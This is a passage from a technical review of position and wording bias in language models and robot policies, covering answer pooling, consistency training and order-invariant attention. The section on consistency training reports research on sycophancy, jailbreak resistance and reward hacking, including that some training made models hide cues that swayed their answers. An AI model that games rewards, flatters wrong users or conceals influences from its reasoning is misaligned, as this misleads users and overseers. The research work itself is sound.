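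Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, got a different result with Claude 3 Haiku. They measured how unevenly its choices were spread over the four positions, with zero meaning perfectly even. The figure was 0.0191 with letters and the original order. Removing the letters alone lowered it to 0.0101, and randomizing the order alone lowered it to 0.0033. Making both changes lowered it to 0.0018, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Jeong and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model had depended on shortcuts. That is hard to believe, because either change alone reduced accuracy by no more than three points. A fault in matching unlabelled replies to the shuffled answers seems more likely.

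Didenko and colleagues say the direction of the bias is still disputed. They cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 92% of the time. In that experiment, only averaging over all 32 combinations of five prompt features solved the problem.

### Measuring the bias once

Even four prompts per question add up over a large test. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, measures the bias on a small share of the questions and corrects the rest. It assumes that

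P(letter i) ∝ bias(i) · preference(the option at letter i).

For about 5% of the questions, the system asks the question in all four rotations and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Every option appears once under every letter, so the model's preferences among the options contribute equally to each letter's average, and any difference between the averages is due to bias. For the remaining questions, the system asks once, divides each letter's probability by its estimated bias, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

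| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated bias | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability in a new question | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After correction | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

In this invented example, the correction changes the answer from A to B. The procedure takes 1.15 prompts per question on average, compared with 4 for rotating every question. Across 20 models, PriDe reduced bias more than rotation did with the same small number of prompts. The bias estimate was similar whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. It also worked reasonably well on other subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

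PriDe needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide, so Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them from 100 replies for GPT-3.5. The method also applies the same correction to every question, whereas rotating the options measures the bias on each question separately. If a question's bias is unusually strong or weak, some of it will remain after PriDe's correction, and reordering the options could still change the answer.

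Jeong and colleagues' method, SCOPE, measures position bias by asking the model thousands of times to choose between random letters and recording how often it picks each position. If the model picks position i with probability pᵢ, SCOPE places the correct answer to each test question at position i with a probability proportional to 1/pᵢ. For example, if a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, SCOPE places the correct answer in those positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time.

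This requires an answer key, so SCOPE can test a model but can't improve its answers to a user's question. It also overcorrects, penalising biased guessing more than unbiased guessing. The model in the example would score 19.2%, while one that guessed evenly would score 25%. Jeong and colleagues state as a theorem that a model choosing by position alone will be right exactly 1/n of the time, but their proof shows only that it will be right at most 1/n of the time. Placing the correct answer in each position with equal probability would give both models an expected score of 25%, and wouldn't require measuring their biases.

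## When does pooling answers over paraphrases help?

Since nobody can list every wording of a question, a developer who wants answers that don't depend on the wording has to choose some rewordings and pool the answers to those. This is prompt ensembling, and it usually has four steps:

1. A model writes several rewordings of the question.
2. A person or another model checks that each rewording still asks the same thing, and discards those that don't.
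3. The system puts each remaining version to the model.
4. It combines the replies by a majority vote, an average or a weighted average.

Li and colleagues trace the method to Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020), who pooled answers over rewordings of a query in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* A later method, *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022), also combines prompts of unequal quality. Both methods give more weight to prompts that seem more accurate. A developer can often estimate a prompt's accuracy for a benchmark, but rarely for a question that a user has just typed.

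### The condition for success

In terms of the earlier split of an error into bias and noise, let b₁ be the bias of the original wording and b̄ the average bias over the panel. Leaving noise aside, an average over the panel is more accurate than the original wording only if

|b̄| < |b₁|.

Suppose a model should answer yes 60% of the time, and the original wording gets 64%. If two rewordings get 75% and 45%, their biases cancel and the average of all three is 61.3%. If they get 75% and 80%, the average is 73%, which is worse than the original wording alone. Pooling is also safe if the rewordings are no more biased than the original, since their average then can't be more biased either. A developer can't work out from the algebra which case applies, so Li and colleagues measured it.

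### A robot that learned one sentence per task

Li and colleagues studied robot policies, which are models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They mainly studied OpenVLA, a policy built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They tested it in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects. The version they used had learned ten tasks with one instruction per task, and the standard test uses the same ten instructions. One instruction is to put a black bowl, which stands between a plate and a ramekin, onto the plate.

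At each step, the pooled system queried the policy with several instructions and executed the medoid, the proposed action closest to all the others. Averaging the actions could be dangerous, because combining a grasp from the left of a bowl with one from the right would cause a collision. The table gives success rates over 250 attempts, with the same starting positions in every row.

| What the robot executes | Success |
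|---|---|
| The action for the training instruction | 85.6% |
| The action for one paraphrase, kept for the whole attempt | 47.6% |
| The action for the training instruction or one of three paraphrases, chosen at random at each step | 66.4% |
| The medoid of the same four | 68.8% |
| The medoid of the three paraphrases alone | 53.2% |
| The action for whichever of the three paraphrases the policy is most confident about | 57.6% |
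| The medoid of four random samples from the training instruction | 86.4% |
| The medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |

Pooling the training instruction with three paraphrases lowered performance by 16.8 percentage points, far more than the 2-point difference between two runs of the baseline. The medoid did little better than a random choice at each step. It selected the training instruction's action at only 28% of steps, so the robot followed an action from a paraphrase at the other 72%.

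The tests with repeated samples show that the medoid rule was not the problem. With four samples from the training instruction, it did as well as the ordinary policy. With four samples from one paraphrase, it beat that paraphrase's most probable action by 10.4 points but stayed 27.6 points below the training instruction. Li and colleagues attribute the 10.4 points to noise reduction, but choosing the most probable action involves no sampling noise, so a single random sample from the same paraphrase is a fairer baseline. The medoid rule beat that baseline by 6.4 points, and the interval for this gain includes zero after allowing for the choice of tasks.

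A real user wouldn't know the training instruction, so the most practical panel contains only paraphrases. That panel scored 5.6 points above a single paraphrase (interval −0.8 to 12.0) and 32.4 points below the training instruction. Some of the paraphrases' errors may have cancelled out, but most of the loss came from a bias they shared.

Confidence was a poor guide to which wording to trust. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest confidence gained about 10 points over using a single paraphrase. But when Li and colleagues added the training instruction as a fourth candidate, it had the highest confidence at only 37% of steps, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In that smaller test of 100 attempts, choosing by confidence succeeded 13 points less often than using the training instruction alone.

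Paraphrasing did not measurably hurt a stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in three of the four groups of tasks, partly because the policy hardly needed the instruction. In one group, it fetched the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different one, because it could infer the task from the scene. In the fourth group, where only the instruction identified the goal, performance fell by 10.4 points with one paraphrase, 6.8 with pooled paraphrases alone, and 4.0 when the paraphrases were pooled with the training instruction.

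### Retraining on paraphrases

If a policy fails on paraphrases because it has never seen them, training on them should help. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for about another hour on its original demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 phrasings of the ten tasks. They gave a control policy the same extra training with the original instructions.

| Policy | Training instruction | Paraphrase of a kind used in retraining | Paraphrase withheld from retraining |
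|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Retrained on original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control rules out extra training as the explanation. The gain also held on more conversational phrasings that the policy had not been trained on, though a language model had written these too.

A policy can become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction, so Li and colleagues also gave the retrained policy instructions for the wrong task. It completed the original task in only 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% before retraining, so it was still following instructions. Pooling the retrained policy's actions no longer did harm, but it gave no measurable benefit. The retrained policy also needs only one query per step. For OpenVLA-OFT, processing four instructions took about three times as long as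 processing one, even when the four were processed together.

### How far does this carry over to language models?

OpenVLA is an extreme case because it had learned only one sentence for each task, which made every paraphrase a worse prompt than the original. A general language model has been trained on many phrasings of most requests, and it usually loses far less than 38 points, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did in the tests by Romanou and colleagues.

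The original wording of a benchmark question may still have a small advantage. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models on them. Accuracy fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had seen some of the published questions in training, or because some paraphrases were less clear.

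Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores of 22–27% on all six benchmarks, which suggests that they nearly always picked the same option number. Models that do this stay at the bottom of the ranking whatever the wording, which makes the ranking's stability less reassuring.

When a user makes up a question, no wording has this kind of advantage, so the closest comparison in the robot study is between one paraphrase and three pooled paraphrases, where pooling may have helped a little. The large loss from adding paraphrases to the training instruction is more relevant to developers who have carefully tuned a prompt, because adding untested rewordings may make their systems worse.

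### Combining two prompts

Whether pooling helps also depends on how the system combines the answers. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared several rules for combining two prompts to the same model. They started from a limit on averaging. If A₁ and A₂ are the probabilities that each prompt gives to correct answers, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1, then a random draw from the averaged distribution is correct with probability

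w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ ≤ max(A₁, A₂).

So averaging can't beat the better prompt. Two other rules can. One multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and takes the square root, and the other takes the smaller of the two. Both then rescale the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
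| Wrong answer X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer Y | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The product and the minimum favour answers that are plausible under both prompts, so they penalise errors that occur under only one. If the wrong answer X had a probability of 0.50 under both prompts, neither rule would help, because the same error would occur under both.

The limit on averaging applies to a system that draws its answer at random from the pooled distribution. A system that always returns the most probable answer can do better. In the example, the most probable answer is wrong under every individual prompt but right in the pooled distribution.

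Chan and colleagues tested three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of probability assigned to correct answers.

| Model and task | Better prompt | Other prompt | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, sorting words | 37.1 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1, writing database queries | 36.9 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
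| Qwen 2.5, school maths | 84.8 | 66.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Phi-4, school maths | 15.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 77.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

(The averages are not exactly halfway between the two prompts because the method only approximates the pooled distribution.)

Chan and colleagues found that, on individual questions, the product helped most when both prompts did moderately well. If only one prompt succeeds, combining it with the other makes the result worse, and if both succeed or both fail, there is little to gain. This fits Llama's gains and Qwen's loss on maths. Phi-4's large gain on maths is harder to explain, since both prompts did very badly. None of the three models gained on MMLU.

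Each test used a random sample of 100 questions, and the published intervals reflect variation between runs but not variation from the choice of questions. A gain of a few points on one task is therefore weak evidence.

The method is also slow for longer answers, because the system has to compare whole answers rather than one word at a time. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities for each next word gives too much weight to bland replies such as "a great guy", while multiplying their probabilities for complete answers favours "Carl Sagan". Their system approximates the second calculation by writing ten answers in parallel and replacing unpromising ones with copies of better ones as it goes. On one task this took 4.6 seconds per question with Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for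 a single prompt.

### Votes over interpretations

In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. Six older GPT and Llama models each answered all three, and a majority vote over a model's three answers gave its final answer. Rosales and Miret report that the vote was usually close to or above the best single interpretation in accuracy, and that it did better than a vote among different models.

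A user probably cares more about whether the vote beats asking the question directly. It did so in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The results for GPT-4, the strongest model, were mixed:

| Dataset | Direct question | Best single interpretation | Vote over three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general questions) | 80.4% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| StrategyQA (questions needing several facts) | 74.9% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
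| PubMedQA (medical research) | 68.5% | 79.1% | 81.8% |

On PubMedQA, a single interpretation produced most of the improvement, so voting added little. The interpretation prompts also included an instruction to add relevant facts before answering, which may have helped more than the rewording.

Some of the Llama 2 results can't come from pooling. On BoolQ, Llama 2's accuracy on the three interpretations was 9.4%, 8.0% and 9.7%, so at most 27% of questions can have received a correct answer from any of them. Yet the reported accuracy of the vote is 39.4%. The vote may have defaulted to "yes" or "no" when the replies contained no usable answer, and that default would often be right by chance.

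GPT-4's losses are less surprising. If three wordings are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they are instead right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the first wording alone. Like the product rule, a vote works best with wordings of similar quality that fail on different questions.

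### Pooling confidence instead of actions

Even OpenVLA can benefit from paraphrases if they don't affect the robot's actions. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) used them to estimate how likely the robot was to succeed. They averaged the probabilities that the policy gave to its chosen first action over 20 rewordings of the instruction and used the result as the confidence, while the robot still acted on the original instruction. A policy is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence.

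The experiments covered four policies in six settings and measured the gap between confidence and success both as a simple average and with extra weight on large gaps. The weighted measure improved in all six settings, and the simple average improved in five. For OpenVLA, the reductions reached about 40%.

Pooling over paraphrases worsened OpenVLA's actions in one study and improved its confidence estimates in another that used the same simulator. These results are compatible because a wording can be a poor instruction and still give useful information about how uncertain the policy is. Zollo and Zemel suggest that averaging cancels noise from the choice of words. But the improvement could also come from a general drop in confidence, if the policy was overconfident on the original wording and less confident on unfamiliar ones. Comparing against the original confidence minus a constant would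 help test this.

### Do the rewordings ask the same question?

All these methods assume that the paraphrases preserve the question, which is hard to check. Li and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases and a second model reject any that changed the task. They also required each paraphrase to score high enough on a numerical measure of how similar its meaning was to the original. The second model made 115 of the 118 rejections. For example, it rejected a paraphrase that told a robot to drop an object instead of placing it, even though the similarity score was 0.93 out of 1.

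One of the researchers then reviewed the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without seeing which type each was, and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task, even though they had passed the earlier checks. In the main OpenVLA test, 107 of the 250 attempts with one paraphrase (43%) used a wording that failed this review.

Paraphrases that changed the task don't explain the robot's failures, however. The loss was 35.7 points in attempts whose paraphrases passed the review, compared with 38.0 overall. Pooling with the training instruction also lost more on the two tasks whose paraphrases had all passed (28 points) than on the other eight (14 points). The review is limited because it relied on one person, who knew the hypotheses and recorded no reasons.

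The retrained policy lost only 1.9 points on the paraphrases labelled as changing the task, while the control lost 40.2. If the labels are right, the retrained policy may sometimes carry out the old task when the instruction asks for a different one. If the labels are too strict, it is handling harmless rewordings well. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

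Ambiguous questions are a particular problem for pooling. Rosales and Miret judged 33% of a random sample of BoolQ questions to be ambiguous. Their method deliberately chooses different readings, so a two-to-one vote may mean that the answer depends on what the user meant. It would then be better to ask the user than to report the majority answer. Li and colleagues instead told their paraphrasing model to preserve any ambiguity in the original question.

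The instructions for writing paraphrases can also cause changes. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". That is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses how a passage continues, because completing the passage may give away the answer or make all the options fit badly.

### A panel that depends on its starting point

Even if every paraphrase is faithful, the pooled answer can depend on how the user phrased the question. Two users who ask the same thing in different words will usually get different sets of paraphrases, and so perhaps different answers. Exact invariance is possible with option orders because the system can generate the same complete set from any starting order.

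The effect of a wording on the answer can be split into two parts. Let g be the part that its paraphrases inherit, such as a description in terms of deaths, and h the part that changes with each paraphrase, such as the choice of verb. If the two are independent and the system averages over m paraphrases, the variance between users' pooled answers is about

Var(g) + Var(h) / m.

Suppose wording causes a variance of 0.04 and each part contributes half. Twenty paraphrases reduce the variance to 0.021, and no number of paraphrases can reduce it below 0.02. A stricter equivalence check may increase the inherited part, because the wordings that pass are likely to be closer to the original.

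Neither robot study tested this. Zollo and Zemel repeatedly resampled their 20 rewordings and found that OpenVLA's improvements were stable, while some of the smaller changes for other policies depended on which rewordings they drew. But all rewordings of each task came from one original instruction, so the test could detect only the effect of h. Li and colleagues likewise generated their panels from the training instruction, not from user-written text.

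A fixed panel for each question would restore exact invariance if the system could recognise which question the user was asking. Li and colleagues tried this kind of matching with the ten training instructions in each group of tasks. A simple comparison of letter sequences found the right instruction for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases. Accuracy fell to 75.7% for sentences with a completely different structure in the group where the tasks differ only in where the bowl is. A wrong match would give the robot another task's instruction. The method also needs a complete list of possible requests, which a robot with ten tasks has and a general assistant does not.

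## Can the dependence be removed inside the model instead?

Pooling makes answers more consistent without changing the model, but it requires extra calls for every question. A developer can instead change the model, either by training it to give the same answer to every version of a question or by altering its internal calculations so that they don't depend on the order of the options.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Main ways to fail |
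|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling over versions | Several calls per question | Exact for option order if the system uses every order | Shared bias remains, and the panel may depend on the user's wording |
| Consistency training | Training once, then one call per question | None | The model agrees with itself on a wrong answer, or still reacts to changes absent from training |
| Order-invariant architecture | Slower replies, and access to the model's internals | Exact for the order of chosen passages | Accuracy can fall, and wording still matters |

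### A loss for disagreement

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In consistency training, the loss grows as the model's answers to two versions of a question move apart. Let P(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities of answer a under the two versions. One common loss, the two-sided Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

L = Σₐ (P(a) − Q(a)) · ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

If a model picks the safe programme 95% of the time under gain wording and 60% under loss wording, L is about 0.89. It falls to zero whenever the two figures are equal, whether at 80%, 100% or 0%, because the loss measures only how closely the answers agree across wordings, not which programme the model picks.

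Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this loss to BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They wrote several phrasings of each kind of fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y", and summed L over every pair. They then added BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words to this sum. They trained on three kinds of fact and tested on 25 others.

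| Model | Accuracy | Pairs of phrasings that agree | Facts right under every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before this training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Word-prediction loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

The consistency loss alone made BERT less accurate than a rule that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer. That rule is perfectly consistent, so any consistency loss needs to be combined with something that penalises a constant answer. In this experiment, the word-prediction loss provided that penalty. It also raised BERT's consistency from 58.2% to 60.9% without the consistency loss, which is nearly half of the total improvement.

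Later work extended the idea from fill-in-the-blank sentences to prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) count the prompt-consistency regularisation of Zhou and colleagues (2022) among the methods that train a model to produce consistent outputs.

### Rewarding a judge for the same verdict in both orders

If the right answer is known, a developer can require both agreement and correctness. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained model judges by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies like those that received high rewards. Each of their 22,000 training pairs included an answer that was worse by construction, so the correct verdict was known. In one variant, the judge received a reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders, so a judge that always replied "A" would receive none.

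The table gives results for judges with 8 billion parameters on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs with checkable winners. The paper reports accuracy in each order and the share of pairs judged correctly in both, and the other columns can be calculated from these.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
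| Trained on both orders, rewarded for each verdict separately | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |

The stricter reward increased the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders by 4.8 points, and the share it got right in neither by 5.8 points. The judge became less sensitive to order, though order still changed its verdict in 28.7% of comparisons. Average accuracy did not improve, even though the reward required correct verdicts. A developer who already asks in both orders and counts split verdicts as ties worth half a point would therefore gain nothing from the stricter reward on this test.

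Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers can't matter. It gave the better answer a higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied in 9.4%, while the best two-answer judge was right in both orders in 43.9%. They conclude from this large gap that separate scoring is better, but their comparison counts every tie, and every verdict that changed with the order, as a failure. If each is worth half a point, the separate-scoring judge gets 58.5% and the two-answer judge 58.3%. On JudgeBench, a smaller test with 350 pairs, separate scoring kept an advantage of about three points. Scoring answers separately doesn't remove order effects from the rest of the prompt, as the earlier results with reordered rubrics showed.

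### Copying the answer to a cleaner prompt

Some versions of a question differ only by an addition that should be irrelevant, such as a user writing "I like answer A, but what do you think?" above a multiple-choice question. Unlike either order of two options, the question without the addition is a natural reference, so the model's own answer to it can serve as the training target.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, takes the model's reply y to the clean prompt and trains the model to produce y when the remark is present. The loss is

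L = −ln p(y | prompt with the remark).

Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared difference between the model's activations for the two prompts, over the text they both end with. Activations are the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer as it reads a prompt.

The test measured how often a model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions also rose slightly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. The ACT gain was within the margin of error, and ACT also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points. The paper's conclusion that the two methods work equally well against this problem therefore fits the Gemma models better than Gemini.

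BCT changes the answer without making the model process the two prompts alike. In Gemma 3 4B, the outputs for the two prompts became more similar during BCT, but the activations moved further apart.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, BCT reduced the share of disguised requests that Gemini answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The training data contained only prompts for which the clean reply was a refusal, so a model could have fitted the data by refusing everything. This looks like a mild form of the constant-answer problem. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce it.

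They had selected those prompts because copying the clean reply helps only if that reply is good. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it isn't by fine-tuning models to misbehave in specific ways, then applying several kinds of consistency training. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55 percentage points on average, and BCT reduced it by 48. But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT, although the BCT increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani say their results differ from the Gemma and Gemini results because their models were often sycophantic on the clean prompts too, so the replies they were trained to copy were often sycophantic.

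### What if no version is clean?

Neither "200 saved" nor "400 die" is a neutral reference for the other. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose a method that can do without one. It draws many replies to each version and measures the rate p at which some behaviour occurs, such as choosing the safe programme. It also sets a target rate, p*. Each reply then earns the reward

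r = −(p − p*) · (T − p),

where T is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 40% of replies to one version and the target is 5%. A reply that shows it earns −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14, so training pushes the rate down. When p equals p*, every reply earns zero.

The training target can be the rate under a clean prompt or the average rate over all the versions. Training toward the average would build the panel's pooled answer into the model, so that one call could produce it. The choice of versions would matter as much as it does in pooling. The experiments used only a clean prompt as the target, so training toward the average is untested.

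A choice between programmes has no correct answer to check against, so the accuracy requirement that protected the judges can't be used here. Imran and colleagues describe an optional *anchor* reward that keeps the reference rates close to their values before training, which would stop the model from drifting to 100% or 0% under every version. A developer should also check that the model's answers still depend on what the question says, as the robot researchers did by using instructions for the wrong task. For the outbreak question, the developer would lower the number of people the safe programme saves from 200 to 20. A model that is consistent but still responds to the question's content should then choose that programme less often under every framing.

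### Does consistency carry over to new kinds of change?

BERT became more consistent on kinds of fact it had not been trained on, and the robot policy handled a type of paraphrase withheld from its retraining. But in both cases the new inputs were still rewordings of a short sentence. In a harder test, Imran and colleagues trained two models on questions accompanied by someone else's argument for a wrong option, then tested them on five other cues, including a trivial fact about the wrong option and a series of worked examples with wrong answers.

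Averaged over the five new cues, both BCT and rate matching made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to switch to the wrong option. With GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching did. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to follow one cue, a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn. That was the only cue spread over more than one turn, so BCT may have taught the model something specific to single prompts.

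Many of the switches in these results were probably due to chance. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which neither model exceeded 25% accuracy, and the researchers compared one reply with the cue to one reply without it. The researchers also didn't test position bias, so the experiment can't show whether training against misleading remarks makes a model less sensitive to the order of its options.

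As another side effect, BCT made the models less likely to mention the cue when it still changed their answer, because it had trained them to reproduce text written without the cue. Someone reading the reasoning would then have less warning that the cue had mattered. Rate matching largely avoided this because its reward depends on the chosen behaviour, not on the rest of the reply. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 replies per question.

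### Removing order from the architecture

Training can reduce the effect of order, and a change of architecture can guarantee that order has no effect. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text using attention, a mechanism by which each token takes in information from other tokens and gives some more weight than others. Order matters because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, and because the weights depend on how far apart two tokens are.

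Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, change both with a method called PINE, which needs no training. The user marks the passages whose order should be irrelevant, such as two answers for a judge or a set of search results. At every layer, PINE then does the following:

1. It lets the passages attend to one another in both directions, while words within a passage keep their normal order.
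2. For each passage, it calculates how much attention the passage would pay to each of the others if position played no part.
3. It assigns new positions, putting the passage itself last and the passages it attends to most closest to it.
4. It does the same for each token after the passages, including those of the reply.

If passage X attends more to Y than to Z, the order used for X is Z, Y, X, whichever order the user typed. Y and Z each get their own order in the same way. None of these steps uses the original positions, so if a layer's inputs don't depend on the original order, neither do its outputs. The same argument applies to each following layer, so the final answer is exactly invariant to the original order.

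An invariant answer can still be wrong. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, with the average of the two fixed orders added.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
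| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE typically gains 8 to 10 points over the shuffled order. That baseline seems too low, because shuffling should give a result between the two fixed orders, but for four of these six models it is below both. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE gained between 0 and 7 points for five models and lost about 7 for Qwen 1.5 72B. On all of RewardBench, it beat pooling over both orders by less than a point for the two models on which the researchers compared them.

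PINE took about twice as long as normal inference to judge two answers, roughly the same time as asking in both orders. With 20 search results it took eight times as long, but trying every order would be impossible. Its accuracy in answering questions from search results was close to the normal model's average over different positions, 1.2 points higher with 10 results and 2.0 points lower with 20.

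An older design, Parallel Context Windows, is also exactly invariant, because it stops the passages from attending to one another. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, it scored 56.5% on the reasoning questions, against PINE's 73.4%, presumably because it is hard to compare two answers when the model can't read either in light of the other. The later ranking model of Bito and colleagues belongs to the same family.

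The guarantee applies only to moving whole passages. If the passages include their own labels, such as "Answer A", swapping the labels changes the text of both passages, so label bias can remain. Paraphrases and frames are even harder to handle this way, because they change the words themselves, and a model that ignored the words couldn't answer the question.

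## If the answer flips when the options are swapped, is the model indifferent?

When a model judge answers "A" in both orders, many developers record a tie, which is a convenient way to cancel a bias. Some researchers who study what models value also conclude from the tie that the model has no preference between the two options.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models to see whether each model's choices fit a single scale of value. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes, x and y, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then ten more times with the options swapped. The share of the twenty replies in which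 the model chose x is the pooled estimate of how often it prefers x to y.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After an initial random set, their software looked for pairs whose estimated values were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The order of the options is also most likely to change the answer when the values are close.

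To turn the shares into values, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's value varies a little each time someone considers it, around an average μ and with variance σ², and that the outcome with the higher value at that moment wins. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. A pooled share of 50% means that the two averages are equal.

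Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and variances that best matched the pooled shares, then used them to predict choices on pairs they had left out. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which they regard as evidence that coherent values emerge with scale.

### The car and the cash

For some pairs, neither outcome won clearly across the two orders. In a random sample of five such pairs, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference this way when the prompt doesn't offer indifference as an answer. They give the example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and a sum of money.

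| Sum | Reply with the money as A | Reply with the money as B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | The money once, the car once |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money both times |

GPT-4o evidently responds to the content of the options, since it chooses the money when the amount is large enough. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it is indifferent between the car and $3,000.

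Their other evidence is that, for a wide range of models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders. If a model always answers "A" in both orders, averaging records a 50-50 split between the two options, so they infer that the model is indifferent between them.

### Other ways to get 50-50

Indifference is only one of several possible explanations for a pooled figure of 50%.

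| Explanation | When the options swap places | When one option improves |
|---|---|---|
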